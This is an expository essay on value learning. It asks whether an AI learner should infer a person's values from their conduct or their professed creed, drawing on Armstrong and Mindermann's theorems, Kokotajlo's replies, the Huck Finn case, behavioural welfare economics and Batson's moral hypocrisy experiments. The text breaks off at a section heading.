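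Limits of this kind cannot confirm one man's professed values from his conduct alone. Suppose an hour of the activity he values more is worth 1 more than an hour of the other. If he values helping more, his (2, 4) day falls 4 short of the best. If he values television more, it falls only 2 short. A limit of 3 therefore rules out the possibility that he values helping more, and a limit of 4 or more rules out neither possibility.

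The learner needs to observe someone who behaves differently. Suppose his sister has the same values but spends five hours helping and one watching television. She falls 1 short if helping is better and 5 short if television is better. If the learner assumes she falls at most 2 short, it can rule out that television is better. But if everyone the learner can observe watches too much television, observing more of them won't help.

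### When the ranker shares the failing

A person's rankings can correct his conduct only if his fault affects how he acts without affecting his judgement. This is often true of a lack of skill. A singer with poor control of his voice, for example, can still hear that a note was flat.

The view is true of some weak-willed people some of the time. On Monday morning, a smoker will probably rank an evening without cigarettes above one with them, but on Friday night, with a packet on the table, he may sincerely rank them the other way.

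Ignorance affects both conduct and judgement. A donor who doesn't know that her charity saves nobody will rank the years when she gave it the most money as her best, so T-REX would recommend that she give it more.

Hypocrisy can be an even worse problem. Suppose a man praises fairness but always takes the easier task and leaves the harder one to a colleague, telling himself that the colleague doesn't mind. If he believes this when he acts, he will probably believe it when he ranks his days, and he will rank the days when he took the easy task no lower than the rest. A learner would find that unfairness made no difference to his ranking and conclude that he doesn't care about fairness. T-REX can cope with random errors in 15% of pairs, but that doesn't show it could handle this man's errors, which all favor the days when he was unfair.

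The learner could instead ask him to rank other people's days, since he has less reason to excuse a stranger who takes the easy task. If he ranks the stranger's day low, he has shown that he can recognise unfairness, but he may only want other people to avoid it. And if he knows who will see his answers, he can make himself look good by ranking strangers harshly as easily as he could by praising fairness.

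## The view that behaviour cannot settle the question without normative assumptions

When a man ranks other people's days for a learner, his answers are also behaviour, and the learner can check them only against other things he does and says. In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, the learner has all such evidence, in the form of a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. It also has unlimited computing power, and its task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

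Christiano considers this problem wide open. The table of a person's behaviour already includes the person's answer to every question anyone could ask about their values, but nothing in it marks which entries are mistakes. Learners usually improve by predicting more accurately, but a learner with this table already predicts perfectly. Christiano also doubts that it is any easier to describe how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals than to describe their behaviour completely.

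Armstrong and Mindermann prove several results about this situation, and these are the basis for their claim that every learner needs a normative assumption.

### Any values fit any behaviour

A woman says she believes in vegetarianism but eats meat for lunch on weekdays and vegetables at weekends. The learner knows this policy, π, perfectly. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with π if p(R) = π, that is, if someone with those values and that way of acting on them would eat exactly as she does.

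Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The woman's lunches are therefore consistent with her valuing the lives of animals, the taste of beef or the number of vowels on the menu. Conversely, if we choose the planner first, and it can produce her lunches, some reward function makes it do so.

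In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the learner needs the likelihood of her behaviour given her values, which is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

A system cannot calculate what people value from their behaviour without P(p), the probability that people plan in a given way. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

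IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as the fact that doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Others disappear if the learner can watch a perfectly rational demonstrator in enough different environments. Observing the woman in more environments does not help here, because π already specifies what she would eat in every canteen.

### How badly an assistant could do

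Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show what this ignorance could lead to. Regret here has its technical sense, the reward lost by not following the best policy. If every reward function remains possible, then for any policy the assistant follows,

its worst-case regret ≥ ½ · (the largest regret that any policy could have)

Suppose an assistant orders the woman's seven lunches a week, and each lunch is worth between −1 and 1 to her. At worst, she values every lunch it orders at −1 and would have valued the alternative at 1, so the regret is 14. This could happen with any fixed menu. If the assistant tosses a coin for each lunch, its expected regret is at most 7, and no other plan has a better worst case.

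This bound covers every reward function, however bizarre, and doesn't indicate how likely the worst case is. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that transferring the theorem had not taken much work, and that the paper's main contribution was to show that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs of planner and reward function that fit the woman's behaviour perfectly and are also simple. A learner that prefers simple explanations may therefore fail to reject a planner that ignores its reward function, even though such a planner looks contrived.

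One explanation combines an indifferent planner, which produces the same lunches whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. On this explanation, she cares about nothing, including what she eats.

Another combines a greedy planner, p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function, R_π, which gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. Eating meat is then worth 1 to her on Tuesday and 0 on Sunday. On this reading, she is perfectly rational and only ever valued being vegetarian at weekends.

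The remaining pair reverses both signs. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π

Now she hates meat on weekdays and vegetables at weekends, and always chooses what she hates.

The same reversal works on the explanation most people would give. Suppose she values vegetables at 1 and meat at 0 every day, but on weekdays the smell of the canteen adds 2 to the pull of meat without changing what she values. With both signs reversed, she values vegetables at −1, and her planner negates her values before acting on them.

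| Explanation | Value of meat (weekday, weekend) | Value of vegetables (weekday, weekend) | What an assistant would order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted vegetarian | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Vegetables every day |
| Tempted vegetarian, both signs reversed | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | Meat every day |
| Indifferent planner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy planner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | What she eats now |
| Greedy planner, both signs reversed | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Vegetables on weekdays, meat at weekends |

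All five explanations predict every lunch correctly.

### Why simplicity does not remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces the woman's policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. A few more lines turn that program into a degenerate pair, such as one whose reward function gives 1 for whatever the program would do and 0 otherwise. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant, c, longer than the shortest compatible pair. Reversing two signs also takes very little code, so the explanations that describe the tempted vegetarian and her opposite differ in length by at most c.

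These proofs apply to what Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable programming language, in which such conversions add at most c. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stood for the tempted vegetarian and every other explanation was enormously long. The term "reasonable language" has no settled definition, though in ordinary languages a search for the highest score takes only a few lines.

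Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs still do well if the measure includes running time. Penalising complexity only in the reward function favours the reward of zero, and penalising it only in the planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would admit mixtures, such as a model in which a woman eats from pure routine on weekdays and plans greedily at weekends.

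So far, this shows that some bad explanations are short. A learner that prefers short explanations will go wrong only if the right one is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three arguments.

They argue first that human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of *anchoring bias*. A full account would have to specify how large the effect is for each person and explain why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

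They also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A reasonable interpretation of the woman's lunches therefore contains information about the interpreter that is not in the policy alone. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for turning behaviour into values.

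### The same argument applied to physics

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this argument would also defeat the search for physical laws. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Here too, some pairs are degenerate. The universe could have begun as an empty void, with one law that makes E happen, or the initial conditions could be all of E, with laws that do nothing. Descriptions of both pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest description of E.

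The three arguments for the conjecture carry over. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that E does not, and physicists have searched for them for a long time without finishing. The choice of pair matters because people use laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. The void theory always implies that nothing would have changed, even if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

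Kokotajlo suggested that the intended pair might be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour. Any degenerate pair for the woman needs a program that generates her lunches. If the shortest such program describes a vegetarian tempted by a canteen, every degenerate pair includes that description and adds something to it. A learner that tried programs from shortest to longest would then find that description before any degenerate pair.

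He thinks none of the arguments for the conjecture rules this out. The intended pair can be very complicated and still be the simplest one that works. Any way of generating a policy, including the shortest, contains more information than the policy itself. Physicists, like people who interpret each other, rely on hunches and rules of thumb, so their failure to finish doesn't show that a full search would fail.

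The word "comparable" in the proofs also deserves some suspicion, because two explanations can be comparable in length but very far apart in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. The reviewer who praised the simplicity result made a related complaint about an earlier draft, that the constant could be large.

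Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, which is like predicting the woman's lunches. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have finished, but the learner would still have to separate her values from her mistakes. Kokotajlo objected that physicists also want to answer "what if" questions, which requires separating laws from conditions.

Armstrong also pointed out that the intended pair determines how far the woman falls short of her values in every situation. Under the degenerate pairs this is trivial, because she always does as well as possible or always as badly as possible. He compared the intended pair to a compressed file containing two pictures, one of her behaviour and one of her errors. That file must be larger than one containing only the picture of her behaviour, unless some simple procedure can derive the second picture from the first. Kokotajlo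 objected that this begs the question, because such a procedure exists if his hypothesis is true. Armstrong replied that nobody has found one, which is some evidence against the hypothesis.

Another commenter pointed out what is probably the most important difference from physics. In the history of the universe, we can see the same laws acting on a vast number of different states, but we see the woman's planner acting only on her own reward function, never on different values.

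### A man who says he cares for the poor

Kokotajlo also offered a test case much closer to hypocrisy. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, he gives where people can see, and his gifts do little good. He may care about the poor and have a separate excuse for each of these facts, or he may want his friends and himself to believe that he cares. Kokotajlo supposed that both accounts fit the man's behaviour equally well and that the second is much simpler.

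If we think the man might really care, even though that account is more complex, then simplicity is not enough to reveal his values. But if we say he obviously doesn't care, and give the simplicity of the second account as our reason, then we are inferring his values from simplicity. Kokotajlo leaned towards the latter, though he thought one case could not settle the matter.

The second account's advantage in simplicity depends on what the learner knows about other people. Suppose the two motives take equally long to describe, and each of the three excuses takes 5 bits. The simplicity prior then favours the wish to seem caring by about 33,000 to 1 (2¹⁵ to 1). But many people never compare charities, so a learner describing a whole population could describe that failing once and refer to it in fewer bits for each person. If each excuse took 1 bit, the odds would be 8 to 1.

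In a third account, the man wants his friends to think him heartless and always chooses the worst way to persuade them. This account is about as short as the second, since a program that looks for the worst option is no longer than one that looks for the best. Nobody would take it seriously, because we assume that people are at least moderately good at getting what they want. Simplicity favours vanity over compassion only once we have made that assumption.

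Kokotajlo's reply therefore seriously weakens one part of the case. Armstrong and Mindermann have not shown that a learner that prefers simple explanations would choose a degenerate pair, and their conjecture remains unproven. But Kokotajlo does not challenge the first theorem or explain how simplicity would distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites.

Even if the shortest program for the woman's behaviour had a part that looked like a love of animals, someone would have to decide that this part was what she valued. Kokotajlo came close to granting this, as he suspected that simplicity was insufficient after all, partly because the best theory of the brain might have many parts, with no natural division into planner and reward. People would then have to debate which parts a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

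### Regret, shame and stated values

Armstrong's own proposals start from the fact that people constantly judge each other's values and mistakes, and often agree. In *Normative assumptions*, a blog post about regret, he defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs with the same policy. A learner could build such an assumption into its prior or apply it as an extra update. No observation can confirm the assumption, so it forms part of the definition of the person's values.

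One possible normative assumption is that expressions of regret are accurate. Armstrong imagines someone who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and who says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Under the assumption, a learner can infer that she prefers the sword. But she could still be perfectly irrational, having wanted the sword, tried to lie about it and failed. If she also keeps trying to get the sword and is pleased whenever she succeeds, a learner that favours simple explanations can conclude that she is rational, but only because the assumption has already connected her words to her values.

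The same assumption would help with the vegetarian. If she regrets her lunch every weekday and never at weekends, the learner can infer that she values vegetables and that something goes wrong at work. But expressed regret isn't always accurate. Armstrong notes that someone may hide her disappointment with a present from a beloved relative, so the learner needs to know in which settings people are candid. A machine that trusted regret too much might also try to reduce it, perhaps by persuading the vegetarian that animals don't matter.

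A learner can't rely on asking people what they value, because people lie and deceive themselves. Training it on statements labelled as honest or dishonest has the same problem, because people would also supply the labels. Armstrong therefore suggests, in a companion post also called *Normative assumptions*, first teaching the learner to recognise the emotions and personal stories through which people understand themselves, and then letting it ask questions.

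Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, the usual one, people offer more for a product after hearing a large, irrelevant number. In the second, they offer more because the seller has complimented them instead of insulting them. The third is the same as the second, except that everyone knows the exchange will be broadcast to the world. He calls the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between, although offers could change by the same amount in all three. People treat pride and public standing as worth caring about, and random numbers as irrelevant.

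Shame, one of the emotions he lists, is ambiguous in cases of hypocrisy. If the woman blushes when another vegetarian sees her eating beef, she may be ashamed of eating it or only of being seen. Shame she feels when eating it alone is better evidence that she cares about animals, though she may only care about thinking well of herself.

### Looking inside the head

The same behaviour can come from different motives and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money, and judge from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These two goals, or reward functions, are exact opposites here. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided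 the variables meant what their names suggest.

But complete knowledge of the mechanism may not be enough. In an earlier post, *Humans have no values*, Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. That description is complete, but the switch could still be coercive brain surgery that overrides the agent's values, a release from tiresome social obligations that had been hiding them, or a change in what the agent enjoys. Similarly, the woman's working week may overpower her vegetarianism, free her from a family that expects it, or change what she wants for lunch.

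Armstrong later proposed looking for values in the comparisons people make in their heads, such as "I wish I were rich". Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan as a kind of IRL in which the machine does most of the inference and people supply the right assumptions. A learner would collect many such comparisons, weight each by how strongly the person holds it, and combine them.

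People's preferences about their own preferences would then adjust the weights. Suppose the woman's taste for meat has a weight of 3 and her concern for animals a weight of 2, so the weights favour meat. If she wishes she cared more about animals and less about meat, the learner might raise the weight of her concern to 3 and lower that of her taste to 1.5, which would favour vegetables. A weaker wish would change the weights less and might leave meat ahead. Somebody has to decide how much influence such wishes should have, and Armstrong accepts that his method constructs a person's values instead of discovering them.

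### A stance that people share

Armstrong thinks that having preferences, unlike having a certain height, is not a plain fact about a person. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we predict what people, and even chess programs, will do by treating them as agents with beliefs and aims. Armstrong's version also allows for irrationality, and its purpose is to find out what someone wants so that we can help them.

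People take this stance towards each other without effort, because they understand others partly by imagining themselves in the same position. They mostly do this in similar ways, so their conclusions feel like facts, though how far people agree is a question for experiments. But Armstrong argues that a machine without this shared way of understanding people could predict everyone's behaviour perfectly, conclude that people are fully rational, and not be wrong about anything it could observe.

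It is uncertain whether a machine could learn the stance from a few examples. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes a hopeful case in which people label some preferences, beliefs and biases, and the machine learns from these labels how to interpret everything else people have written. It could then treat novels and psychology papers as evidence about values, instead of just more behaviour to predict.

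In the pessimistic case, a few labels are not enough to separate biases from preferences. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally much like a taste, and resembles a preference more than it resembles some other biases. A machine would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors elsewhere, and greater intelligence would not help. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Biases often affect the two differently, whereas values should affect both, so the differences might expose some biases with fewer labels. This still assumes that whatever affects both in the same way is a value, so a bias that did so would be mistaken for one.

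Christiano accepts that simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for running a company or designing a city. Progress in cognitive science might eventually show how to separate people's values from their mistakes, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was never well defined.

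## The view that neither the creed nor the conduct is the true value

Work outside machine learning supports Christiano's doubt that the question is well defined. Some philosophers argue that people can act better than they think they should, so a learner that changed their conduct to fit their creed would do harm. Some economists argue that a person's conflicting choices may not reflect any consistent set of values that a learner could find.

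### Huckleberry Finn's letter

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners and believes that helping Jim is stealing. In chapter 31 he writes a letter to Jim's owner telling her where Jim is, and feels better. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him and tears up the letter, expecting to go to hell.

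The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made Huck Finn a standard case of sympathy overcoming a bad morality in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). *Re-examining Huck Finn's Conscience* (1980) continued the debate. An essay in the literary magazine VQR points out that Huck remains convinced that slavery is right and he is wrong, and that he resolves to "steal" Jim, not to "free" him.

A learner that always sided with professed values would conclude that Huck wants Jim returned to slavery and is too weak-willed to do it. An assistant that relied on this learner would post the letter before Huck could tear it up. Huck's behaviour resembles the smoker's, since he favours returning Jim when he isn't thinking about him and gives in when he is. Suppose that protecting Jim spares Huck 5.39 units of immediate misery and adds 8 units of suffering later, in hell. These are the smoker's figures for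 a cigarette, so if Huck discounts the future in the same way, the learner would treat the two alike.

Huck's regret and shame would only make this learner more confident, because he feels them even when nobody is watching and would probably rank a day when he posted the letter above a day when he didn't. A learner that always sided with conduct would get Huck right, but it would also keep supplying the smoker with cigarettes.

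We side with Huck's conduct because we already know that slavery is wrong. If slave owners had designed the learner, they would have treated his sympathy as the mistake. Readers may also be attributing their own values to his "true self", a habit psychologists have studied in experiments.

### When the judgment is the mistake

Nomy Arpaly gives a reason for sometimes siding with a person's conduct over her creed, and it doesn't depend on the observer's morals. A person's judgment about what she ought to do is a belief, and she can reach it badly, by ignoring evidence she has. Meanwhile, her feelings and actions may be responding to that evidence. Following her judgment would then mean acting on a serious error, but if she defies it, her only fault may be that her actions and judgment don't match. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly's conclusion that following her best judgment could make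 such a person "significantly irrational", while acting against it would make her "only trivially so".

Asking Emily for her reasons would not help a learner much. *Acting rationally* (2019), a summary of Arpaly's original article, stresses that she never deliberated about quitting. She could therefore give only her reasons for staying.

But the smoker also acts on a feeling that he dismisses when he reflects, and few people would say that his craving reflects something he has missed. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the feeling depends on facts that bear on the decision. Emily's restlessness would presumably lift if the work suited her, whereas the smoker's craving depends mostly on how long ago he last smoked. A learner could look for this difference in behaviour if it knew which facts bear on the decision. It couldn't learn that from Huck's creed, under which Jim's kindness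 is irrelevant.

*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) argues that people can rationally make two best judgments at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and act on the less comprehensive one. Such a person could sincerely give either judgment if a learner asked what she thought best.

### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Treating undiscounted utility as what a person really values is one example of this approach. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the preferences these economists are looking for may not exist.

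The argument for this view starts with choices that vary for no good reason. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. In another, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and more of them chose an unhealthy one if they were asked in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

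Purification requires a preference that stays the same when the framing changes. Infante and colleagues ask whether perfect reasoning would produce one. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is nearer the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whichever is in front, he can take it without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. So removing all of Joe's errors may leave his choices just as dependent on how the food is arranged.

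Even if a rational person must have a preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and Joe would not have had it all along.

The statistician Leonard Savage once went through something like this himself. He considered two pairs of gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
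| 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. If u is the utility of a prize and winning nothing is worth 0, the first preference requires 0.11 · u($500,000) to be greater than 0.10 · u($2,500,000), and the second requires it to be smaller. Savage then pictured the prizes as attached to 100 lottery tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so he thought only about the other 11, decided he would rather have the certain $500,000, and switched from 4 to 3. He felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this reasoning led to the only correct answer. He could instead have trusted his preference for gamble 4 and switched from 1 to 2.

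They conclude that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained the psychology of the agent inside. Identifying that agent with slow, reflective thought does not help much. Such thought evolved after faster processes, perhaps to support them, and may not be able to make consistent decisions by itself.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the reward function similarly corresponds to the inner agent's values and the planner to the shell. If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no correct pair of planner and reward function for a normative assumption to pick out.

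### Replies from welfare economics

The people Infante and colleagues criticize include the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats preferences as judgments that take in everything the person thinks relevant, so they can be mistaken like any other judgment. Infante and colleagues reply that sound judgments must be consistent but needn't rank every pair of options. In a later exchange, *On the Econ within*, they acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticized.

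*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. It therefore doesn't have to explain the psychology of a perfect reasoner. But a student who always values the mug at $3.12 is as coherent as one who always values it at $7.12, so the learner could not choose between the two figures on coherence alone.

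Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's later criticisms and argues that Sugden's alternative, which focuses on people's opportunities, also has limitations.

Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are mistakes, such as buying the same energy on a more expensive tariff, because everyone can agree that paying less is better. They allow that a model with two systems, one far-sighted and one automatic, may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. The smoker might therefore have a settled wish to stop even if the cafeteria customer has no settled wish for fruit.

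### Ranking only what his choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to evaluate options without deciding what a person truly wants. They separate the set of options, X, from the *ancillary conditions*, d, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to its merits, such as when the person makes it. C(X, d) is what the person would choose. Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P* y, if

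y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible (X, d) in which both x and y are available

Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when he could have x. If he sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, the two remain unranked.

Suppose the smoker can abstain on Friday evening, smoke one cigarette or smoke a whole packet, and that he would choose as follows:

| Options for Friday evening | Choice made on Monday | Choice made on Friday evening |
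|---|---|---|
| Abstain or one cigarette | Abstain | One cigarette |
| Abstain or whole packet | Abstain | Abstain |
| One cigarette or whole packet | One cigarette | One cigarette |
| All three | Abstain | One cigarette |

The smoker never chooses the packet when he could abstain or smoke one cigarette, so both of those options rank above it. Abstaining and smoking one cigarette are unranked relative to each other, because he chooses abstaining on some days and the cigarette on others.

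This ranking has no cycles, as long as he would choose something from any finite set of options. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, he could choose nothing from the three together, because he never takes an option when one that beats it is available. The ranking also never implies that he could improve on an admissible choice. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other ranking with this property settles fewer comparisons.

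It can still settle very little. Suppose a person has β = 0.95 and δ = 1, each period is a day, and every possible sequence of decisions is admissible. Their results imply that, if two rewards both arrive in 30 days, he unambiguously prefers one only if its utility is more than 4.4 times that of the other. Otherwise, he might sometimes lock in the smaller reward to protect himself from temptations along the way.

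An evaluator can settle more by excluding some choices. Abstaining beats one cigarette if the Friday column is excluded, but the ranking reverses if the Monday column is excluded instead. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. The choices don't show which view is right. Asking the person choosing which choice should count doesn't settle it either, because he has to answer before Friday's choice, when he is as far from the cigarette as he was on Monday. Nor does going with whatever he chooses most often, because the answer depends on how we count occasions.

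They would exclude a choice if other evidence showed that the person had misunderstood his options or failed to attend to them. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only left. In earlier work on addiction, they used neuroscience to argue that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made near those cues should not count. If the argument holds for cigarettes, Friday's choices are excluded and the remaining choices favor abstaining.

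The same test might exclude Huck's letter. He wrote it before he had thought about Jim's kindness, and tore it up after thinking about both the kindness and hell. A slave owner would reply that the kindness was irrelevant, so Huck had overlooked nothing that mattered.

### Reporting a conflict

Bernheim and Rangel were writing about economic policy, but a learner could adopt their approach by reporting a set of reward functions, one for each condition, and ranking options only where all of them agree. For the smoker, with abstaining at 0 and a made-up value for the packet, it might report:

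| | Abstain | One cigarette | Whole packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | −1.3 | −4 |
| Friday evening | 0 | 1.39 | −2 |

It would add that the man's preference between the single cigarette and abstaining reverses between Monday and Friday. Averaging the rows would hide this. The cigarette would come out worth about 0.04 more than abstaining, and the man would look indifferent, though he isn't on either day.

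A conflict also differs from a posterior that gives each row a probability of 50%. That posterior implies that one row is correct and that further evidence could show which, so a learner with it would keep asking him questions. But if both rows are accurate, more observations from Mondays and Fridays will only confirm both.

The learner would have to apply the ranking to estimated values rather than raw choices, because a noisily rational person will sometimes choose any given option. With α = 1 and these values, the smoker would take the packet over the single cigarette on about 3% of Friday evenings. If the ranking were applied to raw choices, one such evening would be enough to leave the two unranked.

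### The assistant still has to act

A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, even if her customers have no settled preference between cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues discuss a harder case, from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor could fit a model to the answers, remove the parts that depart from expected utility theory and use what remains.

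Infante and colleagues do not object to this if the doctor regards it as *regularisation*, which means tidying the data to fit a model she can use. A statistician does the same when he assigns one address to a person with two homes. They object to the claim that the patient had the tidied preferences all along. An assistant could regularise the smoker's values too, as long as it told him it had chosen between Monday and Friday and let him change the rule.

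The assistant could also refuse to choose between the smoker's creed and his conduct, and deliver whatever he asks for when he asks for it. This is close to Sugden's proposal that public decision-makers should respect people's choices without looking for preferences behind them. But the smoker may ask the assistant on Monday to refuse the order he places on Friday, and it cannot then respect both requests.

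Huck's case is harder still, because Jim's freedom depends on the outcome. An assistant holding the letter must either post it or not, and if all of Huck's choices count, the partial ranking doesn't settle which. The best reason not to post it is what would happen to Jim, and the assistant needs to give that weight whatever it concludes about Huck's values.

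## Whether people hold the moral values they profess

An assistant that has to weigh someone's professed values against their conduct would do better if it knew whether they sincerely held those values. Psychologists have tested this for one value, fairness. Almost everyone professes it, and experimenters can easily give people a private chance to be unfair.

C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, designed the best-known of these experiments. He wanted to know whether people who act fairly want to be moral, which he calls *moral integrity*, or want to seem moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires, which he calls *moral hypocrisy*.

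### A coin in a plastic wrapper

In Batson's experiment, a participant assigns one of two tasks to herself and the other to a stranger. One task is easy and earns a raffle ticket for a chance to win $30, while the other is dull and earns nothing. She decides alone. She will never meet the stranger, who will not learn that anybody made a choice.

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three small studies of this kind with 80 female students. In the first, which did not mention morality, 16 of 20 took the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. According to *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015), the experimenters then told participants that earlier ones had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and supplied a coin sealed in plastic. About half of the participants flipped it. Nine of the ten who flipped took the better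 task, and so did about 90% of those who didn't.

Flipping the coin did little to help the stranger, but it made participants see their own choice as more moral. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who flipped and took the better task rated the morality of their choice at 7.11. Those who took it without flipping rated theirs at 3.56.

Some of the participants who flipped the coin had won honestly, and their ratings might have raised the average. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, checked this by secretly watching participants through a tiny opening in a covered window. Those who lost the toss and took the better task anyway rated themselves at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who never flipped. The paper also found no support for the idea that people cheated because the standard of fairness was not prominent enough.

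### What an honest coin would do

A fair coin gives nine or more wins in ten tosses with probability 11/1,024, about 1 in 93. The result is suggestive, but it comes from only ten people. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran a much larger version of the experiment online, with a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task. Participants used their own coin in two of the studies and a computerised draw in the other. Lönnqvist and colleagues (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, used money instead of tasks, and a Tinbergen Institute (2013) seminar abstract gives the counts.

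If everyone who wins the toss keeps the better task, and a share c of those who lose take it anyway, the proportion who end up with it is 0.5 + 0.5c. The last column gives c, calculated from this formula.

| Experiment | Used the coin or draw | Took the better outcome | Probability of at least this many wins if honest | Losers who cheated (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batson, 1997 | 10 | 9 | 1 in 93 | 80% |
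| Dong, own coin | 101 | 69 | 1 in 6,800 | 37% |
| Dong, computerised draw | 233 | 205 | less than 1 in 10³³ | 76% |
| Dong, own coin again | 242 | 168 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 39% |
| Lönnqvist, money | 26 | 26 | 1 in 67 million | 100% |

It is therefore beyond reasonable doubt that some people cheat, but much less certain how many do. In the two large studies that used people's own coins, most of those who lost seem to have accepted the longer task, contrary to what "nine out of ten" suggests.

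Open selfishness was also more common than hypocrisy in those two studies. In the first, 98 of the 218 people simply took the shorter task, and only about 18 used a coin flip to disguise their choice. In the second, 321 of 607 took it openly and about 47 cheated. With the computerised draw, however, cheats slightly outnumbered the openly selfish, by about 88 to 72.

A learner that sees one person flip a coin and get the better task learns little about whether that person would cheat. Suppose 38% of flippers would cheat if they lost. They are twice as likely as honest flippers to get the better task, so seeing this happen once raises the probability that the person would cheat from 38% to 55%. Seeing it five times in a row would raise it to 95%. An experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing the draw so that the chooser always loses, as *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (Sun, Yang and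 colleagues, 2025) did, because anyone who then takes the better task has cheated.

### How much fairness is worth to a cheat

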